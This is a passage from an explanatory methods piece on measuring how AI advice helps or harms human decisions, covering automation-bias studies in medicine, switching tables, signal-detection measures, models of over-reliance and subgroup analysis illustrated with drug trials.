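Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right and a lot when it was wrong, though even the most experienced group then rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists compares right advice with wrong advice, so it is not the loss L from the reweighting formula, which is measured against working alone. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 75% correctly, the figures would be 5 and 55. Some of the gap could also be due to the mammograms, if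 the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the other 28.

The researchers chose the 30% error rate, so it is not an estimate for any real product. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have led the radiologists to trust the system just before it began making errors. Sánchez considers findings from simulated reading experiments to be signals that need further testing, and does not think the existing evidence establishes how large or lasting the harm is.

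In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors with training in AI would still be misled by a chatbot's errors when they could choose whether to consult it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the design. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious clinical errors that the researchers had inserted.

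About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, scores were 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice. If the errors had no effect on the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 20 points.

This is good evidence that training did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice. But the control group had a flawless assistant, which no hospital can buy. A physician could score lower with flawed advice than with perfect advice and still do better than alone. To decide whether to introduce an assistant, a hospital would also need results from a third group that worked without one.

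Planted errors can make a study overstate or understate the harm from assistance. If experimenters plant them in easy cases, which people would almost always get right alone, the study can show a large loss from mistakes that the real system would never make. If the errors are crude, participants will spot them, and the study will understate the danger of a modern language model, whose mistakes may be fluent and well argued. Researchers can avoid much of this by collecting the system's real errors first. They can then show the original wrong answer to some participants and a corrected version to others, while a third group works alone.

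### Degrees of wrongness

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. If a patient is about to collapse, a predicted risk of 45% is less misleading than one of 5%, though both wrongly put the risk below 50%. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied the whole range in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. As Ohio State News describes in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each of them monitored patients remotely in a simulation. They reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. Every display included the patient's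 vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of it:

- no AI assistance;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Researchers report in AI Frontiers that nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

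These figures express the change in nurses' concern as a percentage of the gap between the average ratings that nurses without AI gave to emergencies and non-emergencies. A deterioration can therefore exceed 100%, which a fall in accuracy could not. If, to use invented numbers, unaided nurses gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 4, the gap is 3 points, and a 60% improvement is a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction. A 100% deterioration is a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, which makes nurses as calm about a patient in danger as they would normally be about a patient who is fine. A 120% deterioration is a shift of 3.6 points, which makes them even calmer.

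The percentages therefore depend on the size of the gap without AI. If that gap had been 6 points, the same 3-point shift would count as a 50% deterioration. We also can't tell from the figures how many nurses would have failed to call for help, because that depends on how concerned a nurse has to be before acting. And we can't use the figures directly as G and L in the reweighting formula, because they describe the two ends of the range, and many of a system's predictions will fall in between.

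### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse study used Joint Activity Testing, a method its researchers have been developing since 2020. *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from the university's data analytics institute (TDAI), lists the two minimum requirements they draw from the study. Evaluators should measure how people and AI perform together, and they should include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly.

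The evaluators first choose a measure of challenge, which is something that makes the task harder for people and the machine working together. For the nurses, this was how misleading the AI's prediction was. The evaluators also choose a measure of performance, such as how well concern ratings separate emergencies from other cases. Then they select cases that cover the range of challenge and have people work through these cases with each version of the tool and without it.

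Next they plot performance against challenge for each version, which produces what Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls joint performance graphs. For a tool like the one in the nurse study, the line starts above the line for unaided work, where the AI is accurate, and falls below it as the AI gets worse. The lines cross where the advice becomes wrong enough that people would do better without it. A steep fall indicates a brittle combination of person and machine. Two versions of a tool with the same average performance can have very different slopes, and the flatter one may be the better choice where the worst failures matter most.

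Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help predict how people and machines will perform in untested situations. This is its most ambitious aim and the hardest to support with a small number of cases. The 462 participants make the results for these 10 patients precise, but they can't make up for having so few patients. If one of the most misleading cases were unusual in some other way, it could shift the line considerably. The algorithm also did poorly on cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so the nurses, like the consultants, had a lot of accuracy to lose. A system that failed on harder cases might do less damage.

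The method is also slower and more expensive than testing software by itself, and AI Frontiers acknowledges that it takes considerable planning and expertise. An evaluator without the resources for all of it can still keep its most useful feature by recording how wrong the advice was on each case, not only whether it was wrong.

### Estimating the error share in use

To reweight the results, an evaluator still needs to estimate e. The most direct way is to run the assistant on a random sample of real cases from the setting where people will use it, without showing users its output, then establish the correct answers and count the errors. If it is wrong on 20 of 200 cases, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. With G = 17 and L = 30, the average effect in use would then be between about 10 and 14 points, before allowing for uncertainty in G and L. If the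 assistant makes no errors on 100 cases, its true error share could still be as high as 3%.

The sample should be local because a system's accuracy can vary between places. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. Given two patients, only one of whom had sepsis, the model assigned the higher risk to the one with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

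Establishing the correct answers is often the hardest part of choosing these cases. In cancer screening, doctors usually follow up the women whom the software flags, so they soon discover its false alarms. Some of the cancers it misses appear only later, between screenings, as interval cancers. An evaluator who counts errors too soon, or who checks only the flagged cases, will underestimate the share of cases the assistant gets wrong and miss the errors that matter most.

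A chatbot's error share also depends on what people ask it and when they ask. Doctors may consult it mainly about cases that puzzle them, where it is more likely to be wrong than on a random sample of patients. The evaluator should therefore sample real consultations, which may require a small pilot. A new version of the model requires a new estimate of e, and perhaps of G and L, since its mistakes may be harder to notice.

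Published benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because their headline numbers can measure something else. Some tests of factual knowledge report how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. To turn this into an error share, an evaluator has to multiply it by the share of questions that the model fails to answer correctly:

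error share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions. A model with the same guess rate that answers only 60% correctly gives wrong answers to 20%. Both figures apply to the benchmark's questions, which are often much harder than the ones people ask at work. The guess rate still helps in choosing test cases, because a wrong guess can mislead people, while a response of "I don't know" gives them a reason to rely on their own judgement.

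## Recording how people respond to right and wrong advice

Even a test with plenty of misleading cases may not show how many errors the advice caused, because the timing of people's answers also matters. Researchers can give the tool to one group and withhold it from another, have the same people work with and without it at different times, or ask each person for an answer before and after the advice. Only the last method can show someone abandoning a right answer because of the advice, but committing to an answer first may change how people take advice.

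### Separate groups

Comparing separate groups comes closest to ordinary use, because nobody has to answer twice. But it shows only net changes in accuracy, even when researchers analyze right and wrong advice separately.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used this design in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could decline to answer. When participants were not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of responses were right without AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

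The researchers wanted to see what people do with unreliable advice, so they wrote questions that a language model was likely to get wrong. They used Step 3.5 Flash because it got them wrong almost every time and was easy to build into their survey. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments therefore estimate the loss on misleading cases and provide almost no evidence about the average effect of a current assistant.

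Nobody can identify the particular questions that people got wrong because they had access to AI, but the two accuracy rates limit what share of questions this could be. It was at least 18.3% (27.5 − 9.2) and at most 27.5%. People therefore lost at least about two-thirds of the right answers they would have given alone.

Accuracy also doesn't show how participants' use of "I don't know" changed. In the third study, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

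| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Without payment, accuracy fell by 17 points but wrong answers rose by 47 points, because people with AI almost stopped declining to answer. In medicine, where "I don't know" might lead to another test, a study that records only right and wrong answers would miss much of the harm. Payment made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without AI.

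Researchers sometimes estimate how often people accept advice by comparing separate groups, one with the AI's advice and one without. Suppose that 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI's answer on a case, compared with 25% of the assisted group. Of every 40 people who would have disagreed, 15 seem to have accepted the advice, or 37.5%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Beyond AI advice* for datasets with separate groups. It assumes that nobody who would have given the AI's answer unaided switched to a different one after seeing the advice. If some people did, the true acceptance rate is higher than 37.5%.

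### The same people at different times

Having the same people work with and without the tool removes differences between people from the comparison, so a study needs fewer participants. In one study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips, then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later.

Researchers can compare the two answers to each clip, but, as with the mammogram readers in the first section, a changed answer isn't necessarily a response to the advice. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time in both rounds, but the mistakes in one round are unrelated to those in the other. Even if the tool had no effect, 16% of cases would go from right to wrong, and another 16% from wrong to right. Researchers should repeat some cases without AI to measure this inconsistency. They should also have half of the participants start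 with the tool, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of AI.

Some studies give people matched cases instead of identical ones, so that they can't repeat answers they remember. This keeps memory from skewing the comparison of averages, but it leaves no case with two answers from the same person to compare.

### An answer before the advice

If people answer, see the advice and answer again within a minute or two, most changes are probably responses to the advice. Some may come from taking a second look. Researchers can check this by asking another group to reconsider without advice.

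A more serious problem is that people may defend an answer they have already given. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessment alongside the image, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its assessment from the start improved their performance only slightly, because they also accepted more of its errors. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

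This estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 participants, and the earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues review, all with lay participants, had mixed results. One found that answering before seeing the advice slightly improved accuracy, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice. Still, if a hospital plans to show advice immediately, a study in which participants answer first could underestimate both how many errors the advice will correct and how many it will cause.

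Researchers can check this by including both arrangements. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had some people answer questions before using a chatbot and others use it straight away, with over a hundred assisted answers per subject area in each arrangement. If final accuracy is similar in the two arrangements both when the advice is right and when it is wrong, the switches in the answer-first group are a reasonable guide to how people respond to advice when they haven't answered first.

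### The switching table

An answer-first study lets researchers sort decisions by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right. The table below sorts 2,000 decisions made with the invented assistant from the first section, which is right on 85% of cases. Each question has two possible answers, and people keep their answer when the advice agrees with it.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Finally right | Finally wrong |
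|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,275 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 425 | 289 | 136 |
| Right | Wrong | 195 | 105 | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 105 | 0 | 105 |

There are 289 corrected errors and 90 induced errors. Four rates follow:

- corrected-error rate = corrected errors / all decisions = 289/2,000 = 14.45%
- induced-error rate = induced errors / all decisions = 90/2,000 = 4.5%
- over-reliance = induced errors / decisions with a right first answer and wrong advice = 90/195 = 46%
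- under-reliance = uncorrected errors / decisions with a wrong first answer and right advice = 136/425 = 32%

The corrected-error rate minus the induced-error rate is the average effect, 9.95 points, as before. Comparing separate groups could only give bounds on the fraction harmed, but here that fraction equals the induced-error rate, as long as the first answer is what the person would have decided without the tool. This condition could fail if people put less effort into a first answer because they know advice is coming.

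The same 90 errors make up 4.5% of all decisions but 46% of the cases in which someone with the right answer received wrong advice. The 46% describes how people respond when the assistant is wrong, which is what someone redesigning the tool needs to know. Someone deciding whether to deploy it needs the 4.5%, because that figure also depends on how often the assistant errs. If a paper reports "over-reliance" without giving the denominator, readers can't tell which of the two it measured.

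With more than two possible answers, the table also has to count switches from one wrong answer to another.

### The radiography study

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to judge whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Participants answered, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

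| Group | Accuracy before and after, AI right | Accuracy before and after, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 49.2% to 62.6% (+13.4 points) | 62.3% to 57.5% (−4.8 points) |
| Students | 44.3% to 57.3% (+13.0 points) | 59.0% to 49.4% (−9.6 points) |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% to 65.2% (+14.7 points) | 68.6% to 64.3% (−4.3 points) |

Students lost more than twice as much as qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong, but that comparison is based on 53 final answers from students and 39 from radiographers. Rainey and colleagues report the improvement with right advice as statistically significant, but not the change with wrong advice.

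The advice was also not the only thing that changed between the first and final answers. Participants gave their first answers one image at a time, but their final answers were about whole examinations, after they had seen all the images. Rainey and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. If so, it could also have offset part of the harm from wrong advice. They asked for another judgement after showing all the images again but before giving the AI's diagnosis. Those answers would have been a better baseline for the effect of the diagnosis, but they left them out of the analysis.

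The design could have revealed individual switches, but the published changes are only net differences in group accuracy. Researchers who collect first answers should publish the full switching table.

### Telling good advice from bad

People can have a low over-reliance rate because they recognise bad advice or because they ignore nearly all advice. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these. Berger and colleagues apply it to decisions on which a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. The hit rate H is how often people accept the advice when it is right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often they accept it when it is wrong. In the switching table, H is one minus under-reliance, and F is over-reliance. Then

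d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c, is reluctance to accept any advice. It is negative for people who accept contrary advice readily and positive for people who tend to reject it.

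The invented example has H = 68% and F = 46%, so d′ is 0.56 and c is −0.19. Suppose a warning makes people more sceptical but no better at spotting errors, so d′ stays the same, and over-reliance falls from 46% to 25%. People then accept right advice only 46% of the time, down from 68%. Induced errors fall by 41, from 90 to 49, but corrected errors fall by 95, from 289 to 194, and the average gain falls from 9.95 points to about 7.3. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if an induced error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an uncorrected one. If people had instead learned to recognise bad advice, they could have avoided the same 41 errors without losing any corrections.

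Published acceptance rates differ a good deal. The second row below uses the previous section's trial, in which 46 physicians worked with a language model. The third uses averages from the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which contain over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

| People | Accept right advice (H) | Accept wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
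|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 68% | 46% | 0.56 | −0.19 |
| 46 physicians | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The physicians did not generally lean toward or against contrary advice, so their errors came from difficulty in telling good advice from bad. People in the ten datasets had the same difficulty and also rejected most contrary advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little overall, which is true if only average accuracy matters. The AI correctly contradicted the person in 21% of cases and incorrectly in 13%. Accepting every contrary suggestion would have raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 at the observed rates. But it would also have raised induced errors from about 2.6% of cases to 13%.

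It helps to record how confident people were in their first answers, because they rely partly on that confidence when deciding whether to take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Confidence protects people from bad advice only if they are more confident when they are right.

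Neither measure is a fixed trait. Researchers calculate H from cases people first got wrong and F from cases they first got right, so a difference in difficulty between those cases can look like skill at judging advice. A low d′ also doesn't explain why people accept bad advice.

### Why advice misleads

People can become less accurate on misleading cases without making any mistake in reasoning. If an assistant is right 85% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and the person can't tell who is right in a given case, the person does best by always following the assistant. Their accuracy on the misleading cases then falls to zero. This may partly explain the results of the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But someone used to assistants that are usually right could reasonably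 have expected this one to be right too.

It is harder to explain how informative advice could make people worse on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't happen to someone who knows how reliable the advice is, knows how it relates to their own evidence and combines the two perfectly. The paper explains average harm by people counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and a blood test multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 50%. An AI that has seen only the same test also reports that the disease is likely. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by four again, the chance rises to 80%, even though the AI added no new evidence.

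In the model, the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the person ignores this overlap completely, advice can lower average performance only when λ is above one half and the AI is weak enough. A stronger AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh the harm from counting the shared evidence twice.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, apply the idea to yes-or-no decisions and add trust, β, the weight that people give to the AI's evidence compared with the weight it deserves. Someone who ignores overlap decides by the sign of

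ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

where ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the log-odds that the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each support. Advice can then do average harm only if λ > 1 − β/2. With full trust (β = 1) the threshold is again one half, and with less trust it is higher.

The average harm in this model is small. In the worst case with β no higher than 1, the AI has no information that the person lacks, and its evidence is a third as informative as the person's. Someone who would be right 84.1% of the time alone is right 82.7% of the time with advice. No starting accuracy gives a loss much larger than this 1.4 points. Double counting can therefore explain a large fall in average accuracy only if people also trust the AI too much.

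Kong and colleagues fit the model to 2,199 pairs of answers from the answer-first part of *ChatBench*, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. They estimate β at 0.285, so harm would require an overlap above 0.86. The estimated overlaps were only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. The data show that people didn't ignore overlap completely, but not how much of it they noticed. They also show no average harm for the theory to explain. The estimate of trust may be low partly because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at each question, a figure the participants couldn't see.

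*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation in which people interpret advice perfectly but look for less information of their own. In its example, treatment benefits 30% of patients by 1 unit, harms 60% by 3 units and benefits the remaining 10%, who are severely ill, by 3 units. Without AI, a doctor finds it worthwhile to put some effort into investigating before deciding, and patients gain 0.364 units on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the doctor's effort leaves 0.120.

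Now an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them. Treatment would slightly help one-third of the remaining patients and harm two-thirds. Investigating them is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them. Patients gain 0.300 units on average, about 18% less than without AI. The doctor, who no longer puts any effort into investigating, is better off by 0.180. Users could therefore sincerely prefer a tool that makes their decisions worse.

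Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen on average when there are only two possible states of the world, such as cancer or no cancer, but it can when there are three or more.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time:

- **Evidence.** If everyone has to see the same evidence whether or not they have the tool, reduced searching can't cause harm, but double counting still can.
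- **Overlap.** Researchers could pair the same people with two equally accurate AIs, one of which draws on evidence the people already have. People who count evidence twice will give both the same weight, while people who notice the overlap will give the redundant one less.
- **Reliability.** If telling people the assistant's true error rate removes most of the harm, they had probably misjudged how far to trust it.

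Answer-first studies can miss a drop in searching, because people have usually examined the evidence before they see the advice. If harm appears only when the advice comes first, people who saw it first may have searched less, or people who answered first may have resisted the advice after committing to an answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to log which records people opened, which tests they ordered and how long they spent. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere, so the participants they paid could have been more accurate because they checked more, or just because they were more willing to overrule the AI.

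## Splitting results by case and by person

A conditional effect is the average effect within one kind of case or one group of people, such as the loss on misleading cases. Medical researchers have estimated conditional effects for decades in what they call subgroup analysis, and regulators sometimes rely on them to decide who may take a drug. Some of those decisions held up and others did not, so medical examples are useful for learning both the method and its errors.

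### A drug that harmed patients with a previous stroke

Prasugrel makes blood less likely to clot, which prevents heart attacks but increases bleeding. *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues, 2007) reports the TRITON-TIMI 38 trial, which compared prasugrel with clopidogrel, an older drug, in 13,608 patients who had a heart attack or were at risk of one. Over 15 months, 9.9% of patients on prasugrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 12.1% on clopidogrel. Major bleeding occurred in 2.4% of patients on prasugrel and 1.8% on clopidogrel.

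Because the drug was better on one measure and worse on the other, the researchers looked afterwards for patients who did worse on balance. They counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds together, and found net harm among patients who had already had a stroke or a mini-stroke (a brief blockage whose symptoms pass).

| Patients | Number | Bad outcome with prasugrel | Bad outcome with clopidogrel | Difference |
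|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stroke or mini-stroke | 518 | 23.0% | 16.0% | +7.0 points |
| Neither | 13,090 | 11.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 points |
| All | 13,608 | 12.2% | 13.9% | −1.7 points |

The identity from the first section shows how little the harmed patients affected the average. They made up 3.8% of the trial, so the overall benefit was 0.962 × 2.0 − 0.038 × 7.0, or about 1.7 percentage points. Prasugrel could have raised their rate of bad outcomes by 50 points before the average benefit disappeared.

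Doctors know a patient's history before they prescribe, so they can act on this result. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label for prasugrel, rules out the drug for anyone who has had a stroke or mini-stroke. Among such patients in the trial, 6.5% of those on prasugrel had another stroke, against 1.2% of those on clopidogrel. Wiviott and colleagues also found no net benefit in patients aged 75 or over, or in those weighing less than 60 kg. The label advises against the drug for most of the older patients, with exceptions for those at high risk, and only suggests that doctors consider a lower dose for the lighter ones.

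### Testing whether two effects differ

A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare whether the results are statistically significant. Suppose an assistant raises accuracy by 10 points among junior doctors and by 4 points among senior ones, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. Only the juniors' gain is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tool helps only juniors. The difference between the two gains is 6 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance.

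An interaction test examines the difference directly. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the estimated effects in two separate groups, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, then

z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The prasugrel trial reports its effects as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly patients in the two groups have bad outcomes. A ratio below 1 favours prasugrel. The ratio was 1.54 for patients with a previous stroke or mini-stroke and 0.84 for the others. Statisticians work with the logarithms of such ratios, and the published confidence intervals imply standard errors of 0.210 and 0.051:

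z = (ln 1.54 − ln 0.84) / √(0.210² + 0.051²) = 0.606 / 0.216 = 2.8

That gives a p-value of about 0.005, close to the 0.006 that Wiviott and colleagues report.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. A tool that halves everyone's errors removes 20 points of error from people who are wrong 40% of the time and 5 points from people who are wrong 10% of the time, so its effects differ in percentage points but not as ratios. A qualitative interaction, in which a tool helps one group and harms another, exists on both scales because the effects go in opposite directions on each. This kind of interaction also matters most for deciding who should have the tool.

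The lung-cancer drug gefitinib is a clear case. It blocks a protein that helps some tumours grow, and it works best when the tumour has a mutation in the gene for that protein, EGFR. *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial, called IPASS, that compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia who had never smoked or had smoked only lightly. The trial's hazard ratio is for the cancer getting worse or the patient dying.

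| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio with gefitinib (95% confidence interval) | Tumour responded to gefitinib | Tumour responded to chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| Mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| No mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |

The same calculation gives a z of about 8. Only one patient without the mutation responded to gefitinib. Before the trial began, the researchers had planned to examine the mutation, though only as an exploratory question, and the result went in the direction expected from the drug's mechanism. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Positive Opinion for Iressa* (April 2009) recommended approval only for patients whose tumours have an activating EGFR mutation.

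Only 437 patients had usable mutation results, though they resembled the rest in age, sex and other recorded characteristics. The harm was faster progression of the cancer, but the final analysis found no significant difference in overall survival in either group, perhaps because many patients switched to the other kind of treatment once the first stopped working.

The reversal did not appear in the clinical subgroups that Mok and colleagues examined, including those defined by sex, smoking history and stage of disease. Gefitinib did better than chemotherapy in all of them. Only age made a significant difference, and both younger and older patients benefited. An AI study can therefore find similar gains for men and women, or for younger and older patients, and still miss a group that the tool harms. That group may be defined by something nobody recorded, such as whether an image has a feature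 that the software reads badly.

An ordinary interaction test shows only that two effects differ in size. To establish a qualitative interaction, researchers also need evidence that the effects have opposite signs. The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for this in 1985. With two groups and a 5% level, it requires each effect to be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions. The gefitinib trial passes, with effects 5.0 and 6.2 standard errors from zero. The prasugrel trial passes by a much smaller margin, because the benefit was 3.4 standard errors from zero and the harm only 2.1.

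### Groups that stand out by chance

ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, found in 1988 that aspirin cut deaths from vascular causes over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. When reviewers asked for subgroup results, the researchers included a deliberately absurd one based on star signs, in which aspirin appeared not to help patients born under Gemini or Libra. In that group, 11.1% died with aspirin and 10.2% without it, compared with 9.0% and 12.1% among all other patients.

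An interaction test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.002, a stronger result than the one for prasugrel, so the test alone does not rule out the star-sign effect. But the researchers could choose the signs after seeing the deaths, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs from twelve. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, so the difference between star signs is not significant.

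The risk grows quickly with the number of comparisons. If a tool affects everyone equally and researchers test k independent ways of dividing people, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Correction protects against this but makes real harms harder to find, so a study that tests three well-chosen splits is better placed than one that tests thirty.

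Researchers can apply the correction for multiple comparisons honestly only if they know how many comparisons they made, including any they examined and dropped. This is the main reason for prespecification, which means writing down the groups, the outcome and the test before seeing the data. It is best to write down the expected direction too, because an unpredicted reversal deserves more doubt than a predicted one.

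Wiviott and colleagues did not choose the harmed group in advance. Their p-value of 0.006 would still be significant after correcting for eight comparisons but not for nine, and they don't say how many they made. The finding is credible because earlier trials had also found that intensive anti-clotting treatment caused more bleeding in the brain in patients who had already had a stroke. In this trial, it happened to six such patients on prasugrel and none on clopidogrel. The same trial found new cancers in 1.6% of patients on prasugrel and 1.2% on clopidogrel, but in a later trial that deliberately tracked cancers, the figures were 1.8% and 1.7%, according to the FDA label. The original gap may have been chance, or bleeding may have led doctors to find tumours sooner.

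In approving drotrecogin alfa, the FDA relied on a subgroup result that didn't hold up. PROWESS, a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, found in 2001 that 24.7% died within 28 days with the drug and 30.8% with a placebo. The benefit seemed to come entirely from the sicker half of the patients, of whom 31% died with the drug and 44% without it. In the other half, 19% died either way. The FDA approved the drug for patients at high risk of death.

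With about 850 patients in each half, the gap between those two effects is about three standard errors, so it would have passed an interaction test. But in PROWESS-SHOCK, a later trial in about 1,700 patients with septic shock, 26.4% died with the drug and 24.2% with a placebo. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011. The trial wasn't an exact repeat, because it selected patients for shock rather than by the severity score that had defined the sicker half. Still, its patients were very ill, like those the approval was meant for, and they did no better with the drug.

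Wrongly concluding that something harms a group usually does less damage than wrongly concluding that it helps. If the prasugrel finding had been due to chance, a few patients would have unnecessarily taken clopidogrel, which was already the standard treatment. An evaluator can therefore reasonably switch off an assistant for a small group on weaker evidence than would be needed to introduce it for that group.

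### How much data a split needs

Suppose a study makes n decisions, half with the tool and half without, and outcomes vary by about the same amount, σ, in every group. The variance of the estimated average effect is 4σ²/n. If a share q of the cases is misleading, the effect on those cases rests on qn decisions, so its variance is 4σ²/(qn). The effect on the other cases has variance 4σ²/((1 − q)n). The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum:

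4σ²/n × [1/q + 1/(1 − q)] = 4σ²/n × 1/(q(1 − q))

The last factor is how many times more data a study needs to detect a difference between the two effects than to detect an average effect of the same size.

| Share of cases that are misleading | Data needed, relative to an equally large average effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 4.8 times |
| 15% | 7.8 times |
| 5% | 21 times |

If one of two groups makes up 15% of the sample, detecting a difference in effect between them takes 1/(0.15 × 0.85), or about eight, times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a factor of about four, which is the best case and applies when the groups are equal in size. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, the required sample size quadruples in either case.

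However, harm on misleading cases can be much larger than the average gain, which makes it easier to detect. Detecting the 10-point average effect of the invented assistant from the first section with 80% probability takes about 265 independent decisions in each group. Detecting a 10-point difference between the effects of right and wrong advice would take about 2,100. But the actual difference is 47 points, a gain of 17 against a loss of 30, so roughly 100 decisions in each group would be enough. Fifteen of those would be on misleading cases, which is enough to show that the two effects differ but far too few to establish how large the loss is.

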